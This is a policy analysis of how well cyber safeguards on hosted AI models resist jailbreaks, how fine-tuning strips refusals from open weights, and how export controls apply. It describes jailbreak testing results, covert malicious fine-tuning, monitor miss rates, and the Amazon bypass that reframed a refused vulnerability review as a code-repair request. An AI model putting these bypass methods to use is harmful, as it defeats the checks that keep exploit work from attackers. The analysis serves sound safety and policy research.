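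Scoring a jailbreak relative to attackers' other tools is a reasonable way to measure added harm, but a poor way to measure whether a safeguard works. As those tools improve, jailbreaks of the same model will score lower even if its safeguards stay the same.

The scores also depend heavily on the baseline, meaning what attackers can already get, and so far the developers decide that. Anthropic wrote the draft with its Glasswing partners, among them Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and all four companies sell AI models. They have an interest in low scores, since a high one could bring a government order. The baseline includes other AI models, so if several companies' models share a weakness, each company can point to the others and score its own jailbreak at zero. The floor stops a company from arguing a score down afterwards, but the company can still choose a generous baseline at the start.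 Anthropic has asked governments and academics for comments, but having an independent tester set the baseline would do more to make the scores credible.

### What testers have found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has a "red team" that attacks AI models with their developers' permission and reports the weaknesses it finds. By the end of 2025, it had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. But the time it needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

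Davies (2025), who leads the red team, reports what is probably the same comparison in *State of Jailbreaks*, where the time needed to jailbreak a model rose from ten minutes to seven hours in six months. It is unclear from either source whether the increase was in cybersecurity, and protection varied a great deal by subject. Safeguards against biological misuse took about five hours to break, while those against other harmful content took about ten minutes. Davies also found that a model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to jailbreaks. Greater capability does not by itself make models harder to jailbreak, so developers have to invest in safeguards.

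The following tests from 2026 covered cyber safeguards, alone or with other safeguards. The figures come from the developers unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Model | Testers | Effort | Universal cyber jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | AISI | Six hours (also reported by the press) | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 | AISI, over several rounds | Often a matter of hours | Yes, in every round |
| Claude Fable 5 | US government, AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own teams | Thousands of hours in total | None found before launch |
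| Claude Fable 5 | Public bug bounty | About 1,000 hours and 100,000 attempts | None, but two jailbreaks for specific tasks |
| GPT-6 Astra | Four private firms | Not given | None that met OpenAI's criteria |

A jailbreak for GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including multi-turn tasks. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) red team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but AISI could not check whether the final safeguards worked because OpenAI had sent it a misconfigured version.

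OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on powerful AI chips to search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. The best one it found hardly affected the model's performance on a benchmark of cyber tasks. With blocking turned off, the model succeeded 83.0% of the time with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the same attack succeeded 10.0% of the time, and 0% after further changes. Yet OpenAI reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, that they appeared to preserve the model's capabilities, and that AISI expects to find more like them. The fall from 10% to 0% is good evidence that OpenAI fixed one attack, but poor evidence that the safeguards would stop others.

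Unlike criminals, AISI could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, and could immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An outsider would probably need more than a few hours to get past the safeguards, but a well-funded one can keep trying for months.

The safeguards on Fable 5 held up much better. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that no tester had found a universal jailbreak by 12 June, and the company said the same on 30 June. The testing took "thousands of hours" across many teams, which can't be compared directly with six hours spent on one successful attack. But AISI helped test both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, so the difference between them is probably real. Part of it comes from Fable 5's very wide safety margin.

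Anthropic also ran automated attacks of up to 400 turns that could go back and retry after a block. They succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic had seen no success on more realistic ones. At launch, Opus 4.8 took over conversations that Fable 5 blocked, so a blocked attacker could still get an answer from a model that is much easier to jailbreak. The block therefore mainly denies the attacker Fable 5's greater capabilities.

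The results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, look good but are harder to interpret. None of the four firms that tested it found a jailbreak that unlocked forbidden behaviour and left the model competent, and older jailbreaks no longer produced qualifying exploits. OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company put fixes in place. The four firms have long worked with OpenAI, and its account of the jailbreak tests includes no result from AISI like those for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, so it is unclear whether Astra would have withstood the testers who jailbroke those earlier models.

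Attackers can also switch to a model from the same company that is easier to jailbreak. OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna launched with the safeguards that OpenAI had built for GPT-5.6. In a test without the classifiers, Sol refused 79.8% of the prompts in OpenAI's fixed set of cyber jailbreaks and Luna refused 87.5%, compared with 91.5% for Astra. However, an attacker who switches to Sol or Luna gets a model that is less capable than Astra at cyber tasks.

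Much less is public about the work of AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. It had completed more than 40 assessments of AI models by May 2026, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). OpenAI describes CAISI's cyber work on GPT-5.5 as a test of capabilities, for which the center also had a version of the model that refused less. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after an update and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic did not say how many hours the researchers spent or how often the safeguards failed, so this verdict is weaker evidence than AISI's results, even though those also reached the public mostly through a developer.

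### Does a bypass turn a hosted model into a shipped tool?

Sceptics argue that a hosted model is no different from a shipped tool because attackers can bypass any safeguard. Developers largely accept that premise. Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and expects someone to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 eventually. OpenAI calls jailbreaks an endemic problem for AI models.

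Control that sometimes fails can still be valuable. AI models and intrusion software differ most clearly in what the maker can do after learning of a bypass. Fortra could only pursue cracked copies of Cobalt Strike one server at a time. An AI provider can change the safeguards on its own servers, and the jailbreak stops working for everyone, including people who paid for it. In June, after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

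Leaked exploits also expire as software makers fix the flaws those exploits use, but each fix protects only the machines whose owners install it, and many owners take months or never do. Only the provider has to install a fix for a jailbreak.

Finding a bypass also takes effort, which matters more to some attackers than others. Six hours of an expert's time is trivial for an intelligence agency but may be too much for a teenager who wants to deface a website. Sharing or selling a jailbreak reduces the effort per attack, but each new user makes the provider more likely to notice the jailbreak and close it. A leaked exploit kit, by contrast, keeps working even if its author finds out who has it. Attempts on a hosted model, including failed ones, also leave traces in the provider's logs.

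Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones, which is some direct evidence that hosted models are better protected than shipped tools. Some of the gap may exist because makers of open-weight models invest less in safeguards, so 15 is probably too high an estimate of hosting's own effect.

### Where patching falls short

A provider can fix only the bypasses it knows about. AISI reports what it finds, but a spy agency with a working jailbreak has an incentive to keep it secret and use it sparingly. The finding that no tester has found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 therefore doesn't rule out one held by someone who wouldn't report it.

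The traces help only if someone recognises them. A jailbreak that makes a harmful request look harmless to a classifier leaves a log that may look harmless too. Monitors also miss things without being tricked. On a deliberately difficult set of test cases, OpenAI's system for GPT-5.6 caught 80.6% of the cyber examples it should have flagged. Patterns across many requests can still expose an attacker, as the volume of GTG-1002's requests did, but a patient attacker can avoid creating them.

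Fixing a jailbreak also doesn't undo what the model has already produced. If a jailbroken model writes a working exploit, the attacker saves a copy, and the provider can't recall it by blocking the jailbreak or closing the account.

Strong models can produce working attacks quickly. In OpenAI's capability tests, Astra took 29 hours to find unknown flaws in a widely used browser and chain them into a working attack on a build that lacked some protections, then another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. An attacker who kept a universal jailbreak open for three weeks, about as long as Anthropic spent on the classifier in June, would have time for a dozen of these 41-hour runs one after another.

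That comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic, because the bypass it was fixing in June had exposed only routine work. For the most severe jailbreaks, the company promises to start introducing preliminary measures as soon as it confirms their severity, and it is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. OpenAI has a similar round-the-clock programme. Both companies' commitments apply only once they learn of a jailbreak, which may be well after an attacker first succeeds.

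Some bypasses are hard to close because they consist of asking for legitimate work. The blogger thezvi argues in *GPT-5.6* that this was true of the bypass in the Amazon report, which amounted to a request to repair code. Repairing code involves much of the same work as attacking it, because a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. The user can then use what the model found to attack the code instead.

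A provider can close such a gap only by also blocking some defenders who send the same request, as Anthropic did with its June classifier. Anthropic later partly relaxed this restriction by letting all users search source code for vulnerabilities, which was probably right because other models could do the same work. The decision would be harder for a skill that only Anthropic's model had.

OpenAI's figures for Astra show that verified access gives defenders back most of what the safeguards block. The model completed 2.4% of requests to create proof-of-concept exploits with the standard safeguards, and 92% with the access that approved defenders get through Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks on a client's systems, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. An attacker who took over an approved account would gain the same access, and OpenAI lists compromised trusted identities, alongside reusable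 jailbreaks, among the threats its safeguards have to handle.

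## Fine-tuning and open-weight release

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. It changes the model itself, whereas a jailbreak only gets an answer out of it. Most customers use fine-tuning for ordinary purposes, such as teaching a model a company's house style or an unusual programming language, but it can also remove refusals. A provider can supervise fine-tuning on its own servers, but it cannot control what people do with weights they have downloaded.

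### Why later training can undo a safeguard

Training is a long series of small corrections. The model gives an answer, a formula called the loss measures how far that answer is from the one the trainer wants, and the software shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. In its simplest form, one step is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla L(w_{\text{old}})$$

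where *w* is the set of weights, *L* is the loss, $\nabla L$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Whoever chooses the examples decides what counts as a good answer. A developer whose examples pair requests for exploits with refusals makes refusals more likely, and a later trainer whose examples reward compliance makes them less likely by the same arithmetic. Nothing in the weights marks the refusals as protected.

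Refusal training changes what a model does with its knowledge of memory errors and login systems, but leaves most of that knowledge in place, partly because the model needs it to repair code. Removing the refusals therefore takes little effort, since no one has to teach the model to hack. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK AI Security Institute, describes refusal training as often easy to reverse for anyone who holds the weights. Giving a model a skill it lacks is much harder, because the trainer needs suitable practice material, knowledge of the subject and a lot of computing time. The danger of a published model therefore depends mostly on what it could do before anyone modified it.

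Service-side safeguards aren't in the model's weights, so fine-tuning can't remove them and a downloaded copy doesn't include them. A bank that downloads a model can add its own classifier to keep staff within its rules, but an attacker has no reason to add one.

### Fine-tuning through the provider

Some providers sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads a file of examples, the provider trains a private copy of the model on them, and the customer sends requests to that copy over the internet. The weights stay on the provider's servers, which gives the provider several chances to intervene:

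- Before training, it can screen the examples and reject the file.
- During training, it can mix in its own examples of refusals.
- After training, it can test the new copy on harmful requests and decline to serve it if the refusals have gone.
- Once the copy is in use, it can run the same classifiers and account monitoring as for any other model.

Early research found weaknesses in these checks. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals for less than 20 US cents. They also found that training on harmless data weakened the refusals somewhat, even when the customer did not intend this. A provider that only checks the training data for harmful examples would miss this effect, so it also has to test the fine-tuned model.

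Testing the fine-tuned model may not be enough either. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024), Halawi, Wei and colleagues built a training set in which every example looked harmless by itself. After training on it, GPT-4 acted on disguised harmful requests 99% of the time. Inspection of the training set, safety tests of the tuned model, and classifiers on requests and answers all failed to detect the attack. GTG-1002 exploited a similar weakness when it split its attacks into innocent-looking tasks.

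These results come from models that are now two or three generations old, and providers have since added classifiers that run on a model's internal activations. The 99% is therefore not a current figure, but the basic difficulty remains.

 

A provider still has controls that don't depend on reading the training data. It can offer fine-tuning only to customers whose identity it has verified, or not offer it for its most capable models. If the provider later discovers that a customer has fine-tuned a copy for cyberattacks, it can delete that copy, because the customer never had the weights.

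### OpenAI's worst-case test of its own open model

None of these controls applies to downloaded weights. A developer that plans to release a model's weights therefore has to assess what the model could do after malicious fine-tuning.

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI played the part of a well-equipped attacker and trained the model to be as capable as it could make it in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this procedure, called malicious fine-tuning. For cybersecurity, the researchers put the model in a coding environment where it could run programs and rewarded it for solving capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve hidden text.

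Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse in both subjects than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had released that spring. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the capability level at which its policy calls for stronger safeguards. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might be slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but that it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI says the results contributed to its decision to release the model.

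The study's design is good because it tests what an attacker would actually have. OpenAI also had more expertise and computing power than almost any criminal group, so the study probably overstated what such a group could have done with gpt-oss in the summer of 2025. But its findings become less reassuring over time, because people can still download the same weights, connect them to better tools and train them with better methods than existed then. OpenAI can't reverse the release if its estimate turns out to be too low.

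The model also passed largely because it was not very capable to begin with. Applying the same procedure to a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra would presumably produce a very dangerous model, and OpenAI would have learned mainly that it should not publish the weights.

### Filtering the training data

A developer that wants to publish a model without publishing a hacking tool can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. The best evidence that this can work comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters (individual weights) from scratch on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats. They then attacked the models by training them on up to 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of such material. The filtered models resisted this attack more than ten times better than models protected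 after training, with no measured loss of unrelated abilities.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information if the request included it. This is a serious problem in cybersecurity, because an attacker normally has the target's software or its manual and can give it to the model. A model working as an agent can also fetch such material itself. The problem is modest in biology, where much of the difficulty lies in knowing specialised facts and where to find them.

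Cybersecurity also lacks a clear body of text to remove. To write an exploit, a model has to read code closely, follow how data moves through memory, notice a programmer's mistaken assumption and write a program that takes advantage of it. Good programmers do nearly all of this when they debug. Filtering out exploit archives and hacking tutorials would remove some shortcuts, but the model could still learn much of what they teach from bug reports, security patches and ordinary source code. Filtering those out too would make the model bad at programming, and few people would want to use it. Bratus made much the same objection to the 2013 definition of intrusion software.

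### Making weights resist tampering

A different line of research accepts that the knowledge will be in the model and tries to make the safeguards hard to train away. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues did this in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) by simulating attacks during training. In simplified form, the developer looks for weights that minimise

$$L_{\text{useful}}(w) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L_{\text{safe}}(a(w))\big]$$

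The first term measures how badly the model does at ordinary work. The second measures how unsafe the model is after a simulated fine-tuning attack, averaged over many attacks, where *a* is the attack and *a(w)* is the resulting set of weights. The developer chooses λ to set how much safety counts relative to usefulness. Tamirisa and colleagues reported safeguards that survived hundreds of steps of hostile training.

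The average covers only the attacks the developer thought to simulate. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the method and found that small changes in how an attack was run could defeat it. A developer has to get the safeguard right before publication, after which attackers can keep experimenting on the same weights for years.

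Even if tamper resistance stopped attackers from fine-tuning a model, it would probably also hinder fine-tuning by defenders. A company that downloads a model to find flaws in its own products may want to fine-tune it on the same kind of code that an attacker would use.

### What testers found in Kimi K3

No method reliably protects published weights, so the cyber ability of the best open-weight models matters a great deal. According to Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced one of these models, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. Between those dates, the British and American government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published a joint test of the model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

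They used two tests. ExploitBench, the set of 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, gives a model credit for each stage it reaches between crashing the program and running code of the attacker's choice. The Last Ones is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The figures below come from UK AISI and CAISI, except for the 76%, which The Decoder reported from the same assessment.

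| Measure | GLM-5.2 (best open model in June 2026) | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| ExploitBench tasks ending in full code execution | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Completed runs of The Last Ones | Not given | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

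Kimi K3 was furthest behind on the hardest skill. It made progress on many of the Chrome flaws but never turned one into full control of the program, which is what an attacker needs. The security firm Irregular reported a similar pattern in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. It judged Kimi K3 substantially more reliable in long attacks than earlier open-weight models, and better than GLM-5.2 at recovering from setbacks, but the model produced no verified solutions on Irregular's harder set of challenges.

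One success in ten runs on the simulated network is more worrying than it sounds, because an attacker who doesn't care which company gets hit can try many. If the true success rate were 10%, an attacker who tried 22 similar networks would have a 90% chance of getting into at least one. Ten runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely, since a single success is compatible with anything from well under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network was also an easy target. It had a deliberate route for the attack, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model started with access to it.

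Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from the test that autonomous intrusion into a weakly defended network is no longer limited to a few closed models. That seems right. In April, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. An open-weight model completed it about three months later, though much less reliably.

Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack the network. The institutes tested the closed American models with their service-side safeguards switched off to measure the models' maximum capability. The comparison is therefore a fair measure of ability, but it understates how useful an open-weight model is to an ordinary attacker. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, flagged nearly all of Fable 5's attempts at ExploitBench. An attacker without approved access may therefore get more exploit work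 out of Kimi K3 than out of a stronger hosted model that keeps blocking the requests.

### How long the gap lasts

In a July analysis, AISI estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It matched each leading open-weight model with a closed model of about the same cyber ability and compared their release dates. It measured ability using 70 short tasks, such as analysing a program without its source code, and the longer network attacks.

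GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from February. On the network attack it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. This puts it four to seven months behind the closed models, compared with the six to ten months AISI had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI is less confident in the network figure because it had fewer networks than tasks to test on. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

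Safeguards barely slowed this testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, refused an occasional task, and AISI simply asked again until it complied.

The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, one long attempt at the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

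Whether a delay of months is long enough depends on how fast the closed models improve. In December, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), its results on a much harder simulated network. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders did not plant a route for the attacker to find. Both Astra models broke through without human help in every run they completed, whereas OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

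AISI ran those tests with OpenAI's cyber safeguards disabled, so the results don't show what a member of the public could get the models to do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that nobody was defending the network and that a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

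GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026. If the delay of four to seven months held, an equally capable open-weight model would appear between January and April 2027. The delay might not hold, because AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will reproduce the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Kimi K3 had not matched them by July. Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was available for download by October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The July assessments predate it, so they don't show whether it has caught up with the April models.

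Providers have some influence over the delay. Some of the progress in open-weight models may come from distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced new measures against distillation in October 2026, including one that stops users from editing the earlier part of a conversation to extract the model's reasoning. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, had already given up trying to copy Fable's cyber skills because of Fable's safeguards. Monitoring and bans on a hosted model may therefore also slow its open-weight rivals, although nobody has measured by how much.

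### Open weights as the shipped tool of 2015

The objectors of 2015 could apply their argument to open-weight models almost unchanged, because publishing the weights turns a model into a shipped tool. A licence check on one country's companies does not stop a similar model from being released elsewhere. Events in June 2026 seem to support this. According to Lawfare, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the US government restricted foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and advertised it as a model that any business could download and run regardless of borders.

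Supporters of controls on hosted models reply that the models attackers can get elsewhere are less capable. An attacker blocked by OpenAI can use Kimi K3, but Kimi K3 couldn't complete a single Chrome exploit in the July test. Safeguards on the best models therefore keep the newest abilities from attackers for a few months, and AISI believes this gives defenders with access to those models time to prepare.

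I find this reply persuasive for the most advanced attacks and much less so for ordinary ones.

Open-weight models are already good enough to help a criminal break into companies with old software and weak passwords, which doesn't require a new Chrome exploit. An intelligence agency looking for unknown flaws in a hardened system loses more if it is shut out of the best hosted models, though it may have other ways to find those flaws.

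The value of the preparation period also depends on how defenders use it. Many owners are slow to patch their machines, so a flaw may still be there when an open-weight model becomes able to exploit it, even if Project Glasswing's partners found it early.

One practical difference between an open-weight model and an exploit kit is size. Woodward and Rogoyski give Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at half a byte each, these would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, dozens of times what an ordinary home computer has. Most people who want to use the full model will have to rent powerful machines or pay a company that already runs it. Such a company could screen requests and close accounts like any other provider, so service-side safeguards can still cover some users after the weights are published. But an attacker can choose a host without these safeguards or, if well funded, buy the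 hardware. Smaller models need much less hardware, and their abilities are improving.

### Where export controls can still apply

Export law is as hard to apply to published model weights as to published software, because a licence requirement can't recall something that is already on thousands of computers. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, where something scarce has to pass through a small number of parties.

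Computer chips are the clearest example. Training the most capable models takes very large numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), credits American chip controls with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead so far, though Chinese developers are finding ways around them. An article in Just Security also argues that controls on chipmaking equipment still impose real costs and delays, but that they are unlikely to determine who leads in AI when open-weight releases spread each advance around the world. On either view, chip controls could lengthen the gap, but they don't restrict models that already exist.

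Publication is another point at which governments could impose controls, and the last at which anyone can stop the weights from spreading. A government could require a licence before a company publishes a model above some level of cyber ability. An American rule, since lapsed, controlled the weights of closed models but expressly excluded open ones. The Just Security article that describes this exclusion argues against controls on open models, saying they would leak and hurt American innovation and influence. It recommends assessing each model's risk and choosing how to release it on that basis. That could mean giving a dangerous model to approved defenders first and publishing it later, or never.

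A licence to publish would also raise a constitutional question in the United States. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, and argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections in case they are. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* calls the permanence of publication the best argument for restricting a release, but would let a government block one only on extraordinary evidence, and only when product safeguards and rules on use could not prevent a serious danger in time. The danger from a model's cyber ability would be hard to prove to this standard before publication, and later proof would come too late to block the release, so the quality of pre-release tests would matter a great deal.

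American law can do little directly to stop a Chinese company publishing weights in China, so a limit on publication would have to come from the Chinese government. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that both governments signalled in July 2026 that they might rein in open-weight models. The US government was considering using the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. As of mid-October it had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation. A listing could make it harder for a company to train its next model, but people could still download the models it had already released.

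### China's draft rules

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. The commerce ministry explained the plan in answers to reporters, which the state broadcaster's 央视新闻 (CCTV News) published as *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

Two of the entries deal with hacking. The draft would ban the export of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code and require a licence for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. The ministry said criminals or hostile groups could use such technology against critical infrastructure, military industry and government systems.

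Other entries cover general-purpose models, which could need a licence if they have at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading capabilities, according to Chan (2026) in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. The draft names no models, but Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed that size.

For a restricted model, the ministry says that the test is whether the technology itself moves from China to another country. Its answers lead to quite different treatment for different ways of supplying the same model:

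| How the model or technology reaches users abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, a website, an app or an online software service | No licence |
| As a light version that runs on the user's own device | No licence |
| On the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Licence, which can be automatic |
| On other servers abroad | Licence |
| By open-source publication | Automatic licence, granted almost as soon as the exporter files |
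| Already public through open-source release or an academic paper | Outside the controls |

Like the reply to the 2015 comparison, the draft distinguishes between models that users reach over the internet and models that they have copies of. But it is most lenient on published weights, where a security control would be strictest. A Chinese developer would need an ordinary licence to install a restricted model on one foreign customer's servers, yet could get an automatic licence to publish the same weights to everybody. The ministry says it wants to encourage open-source development, and Chinese companies have won many foreign customers that way. The leniency makes sense as industrial policy, but the draft would do almost nothing to reduce the cyber risk from published weights.

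The ban on malicious-code technology might apply more broadly, depending on how officials interpret it. It would clearly cover a specialised malware generator. A general coding model that can write malware on request is harder to classify, as is one whose refusals an outsider could remove in an afternoon. Banning all such models would stop the release of ordinary programming tools, but exempting them all would leave out the models that attackers actually use. The drafters of the 2013 Wassenaar entries faced much the same choice.

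While the ministries consider the comments they invited until 15 November, exporters must register certain transfers before making them. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration by 22 October to publish models openly and license them abroad. The news came from a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that the account also said AI companies could continue commercialising their models "as usual". Registration still gives Beijing advance notice of releases, which it could later use to block them.

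## Export control of a hosted model: the Claude Fable 5 case

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that foreign nationals could not use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence, even though users never receive the weights. It withdrew the requirement 18 days later, after Anthropic had tightened Fable 5's safeguards. China's draft, by contrast, would let companies serve a restricted model to foreign users through an API without a licence.

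### From release to reprieve

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. That day it also released Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few Project Glasswing partners. A week earlier, the White House had issued an executive order that let AI developers volunteer to work with the government on releasing powerful models.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to the administration. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, but it also sells its own AI models.

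At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence for any export, re-export or transfer of either model. The requirement covered every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg story carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

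The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. He had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, and he attached a list of them. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Their foreign employees could also use the model, as could Anthropic's, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. The same day, another AI developer released its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The government had requested this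 limited release, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited his officials' evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier against the Amazon technique, and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell them promptly about significant jailbreaks, and let them test the fixes. It said it would provide staff and computing for joint research and work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard.

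Users got Fable 5 back on 1 July. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", although no law required the company to get approval before releasing a model. Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) concluded that the United States still had what amounted to a licensing regime for the most advanced models.

### What the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do

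Katie Moussouris, a security executive who spent years on the US expert group that renegotiated the Wassenaar entries, read the Amazon paper because Anthropic had privately asked for her opinion. She believed she was the only outside expert who had seen it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers took open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted, and asked several models to review it for security issues. When Fable 5 refused, the researchers asked it to fix the code instead. They then turned the output into scripts that test the repairs, which took several manual steps.

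Anthropic describes the result a little differently, saying that the model identified a number of vulnerabilities and produced code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. The two accounts may well describe the same material, because code that tests a repair can also demonstrate an exploit. Suppose a program copies a user's name into a space that holds 64 characters without checking the length. The repair is a line that rejects longer names. The obvious test is a script that submits a name of 300 characters, which crashes the old version and gets an error message from the new one. An attacker could use the same script to crash any unrepaired copy.

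Moussouris argues that the behaviour was not a bypass. Defenders need a model that will fix the bugs in a file, explain why the fix matters and write tests to confirm it. In her view, removing this ability from any capable model, including foreign ones that US export law cannot reach, would make it worse at defence. She compares the order with the 2013 Wassenaar wording, which also covered defensive work its drafters had not meant to control.

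Anthropic tested other models on the same material and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic conceded that its safeguards should have blocked the request, and called the behaviour a borderline case within Fable 5's safety margin.

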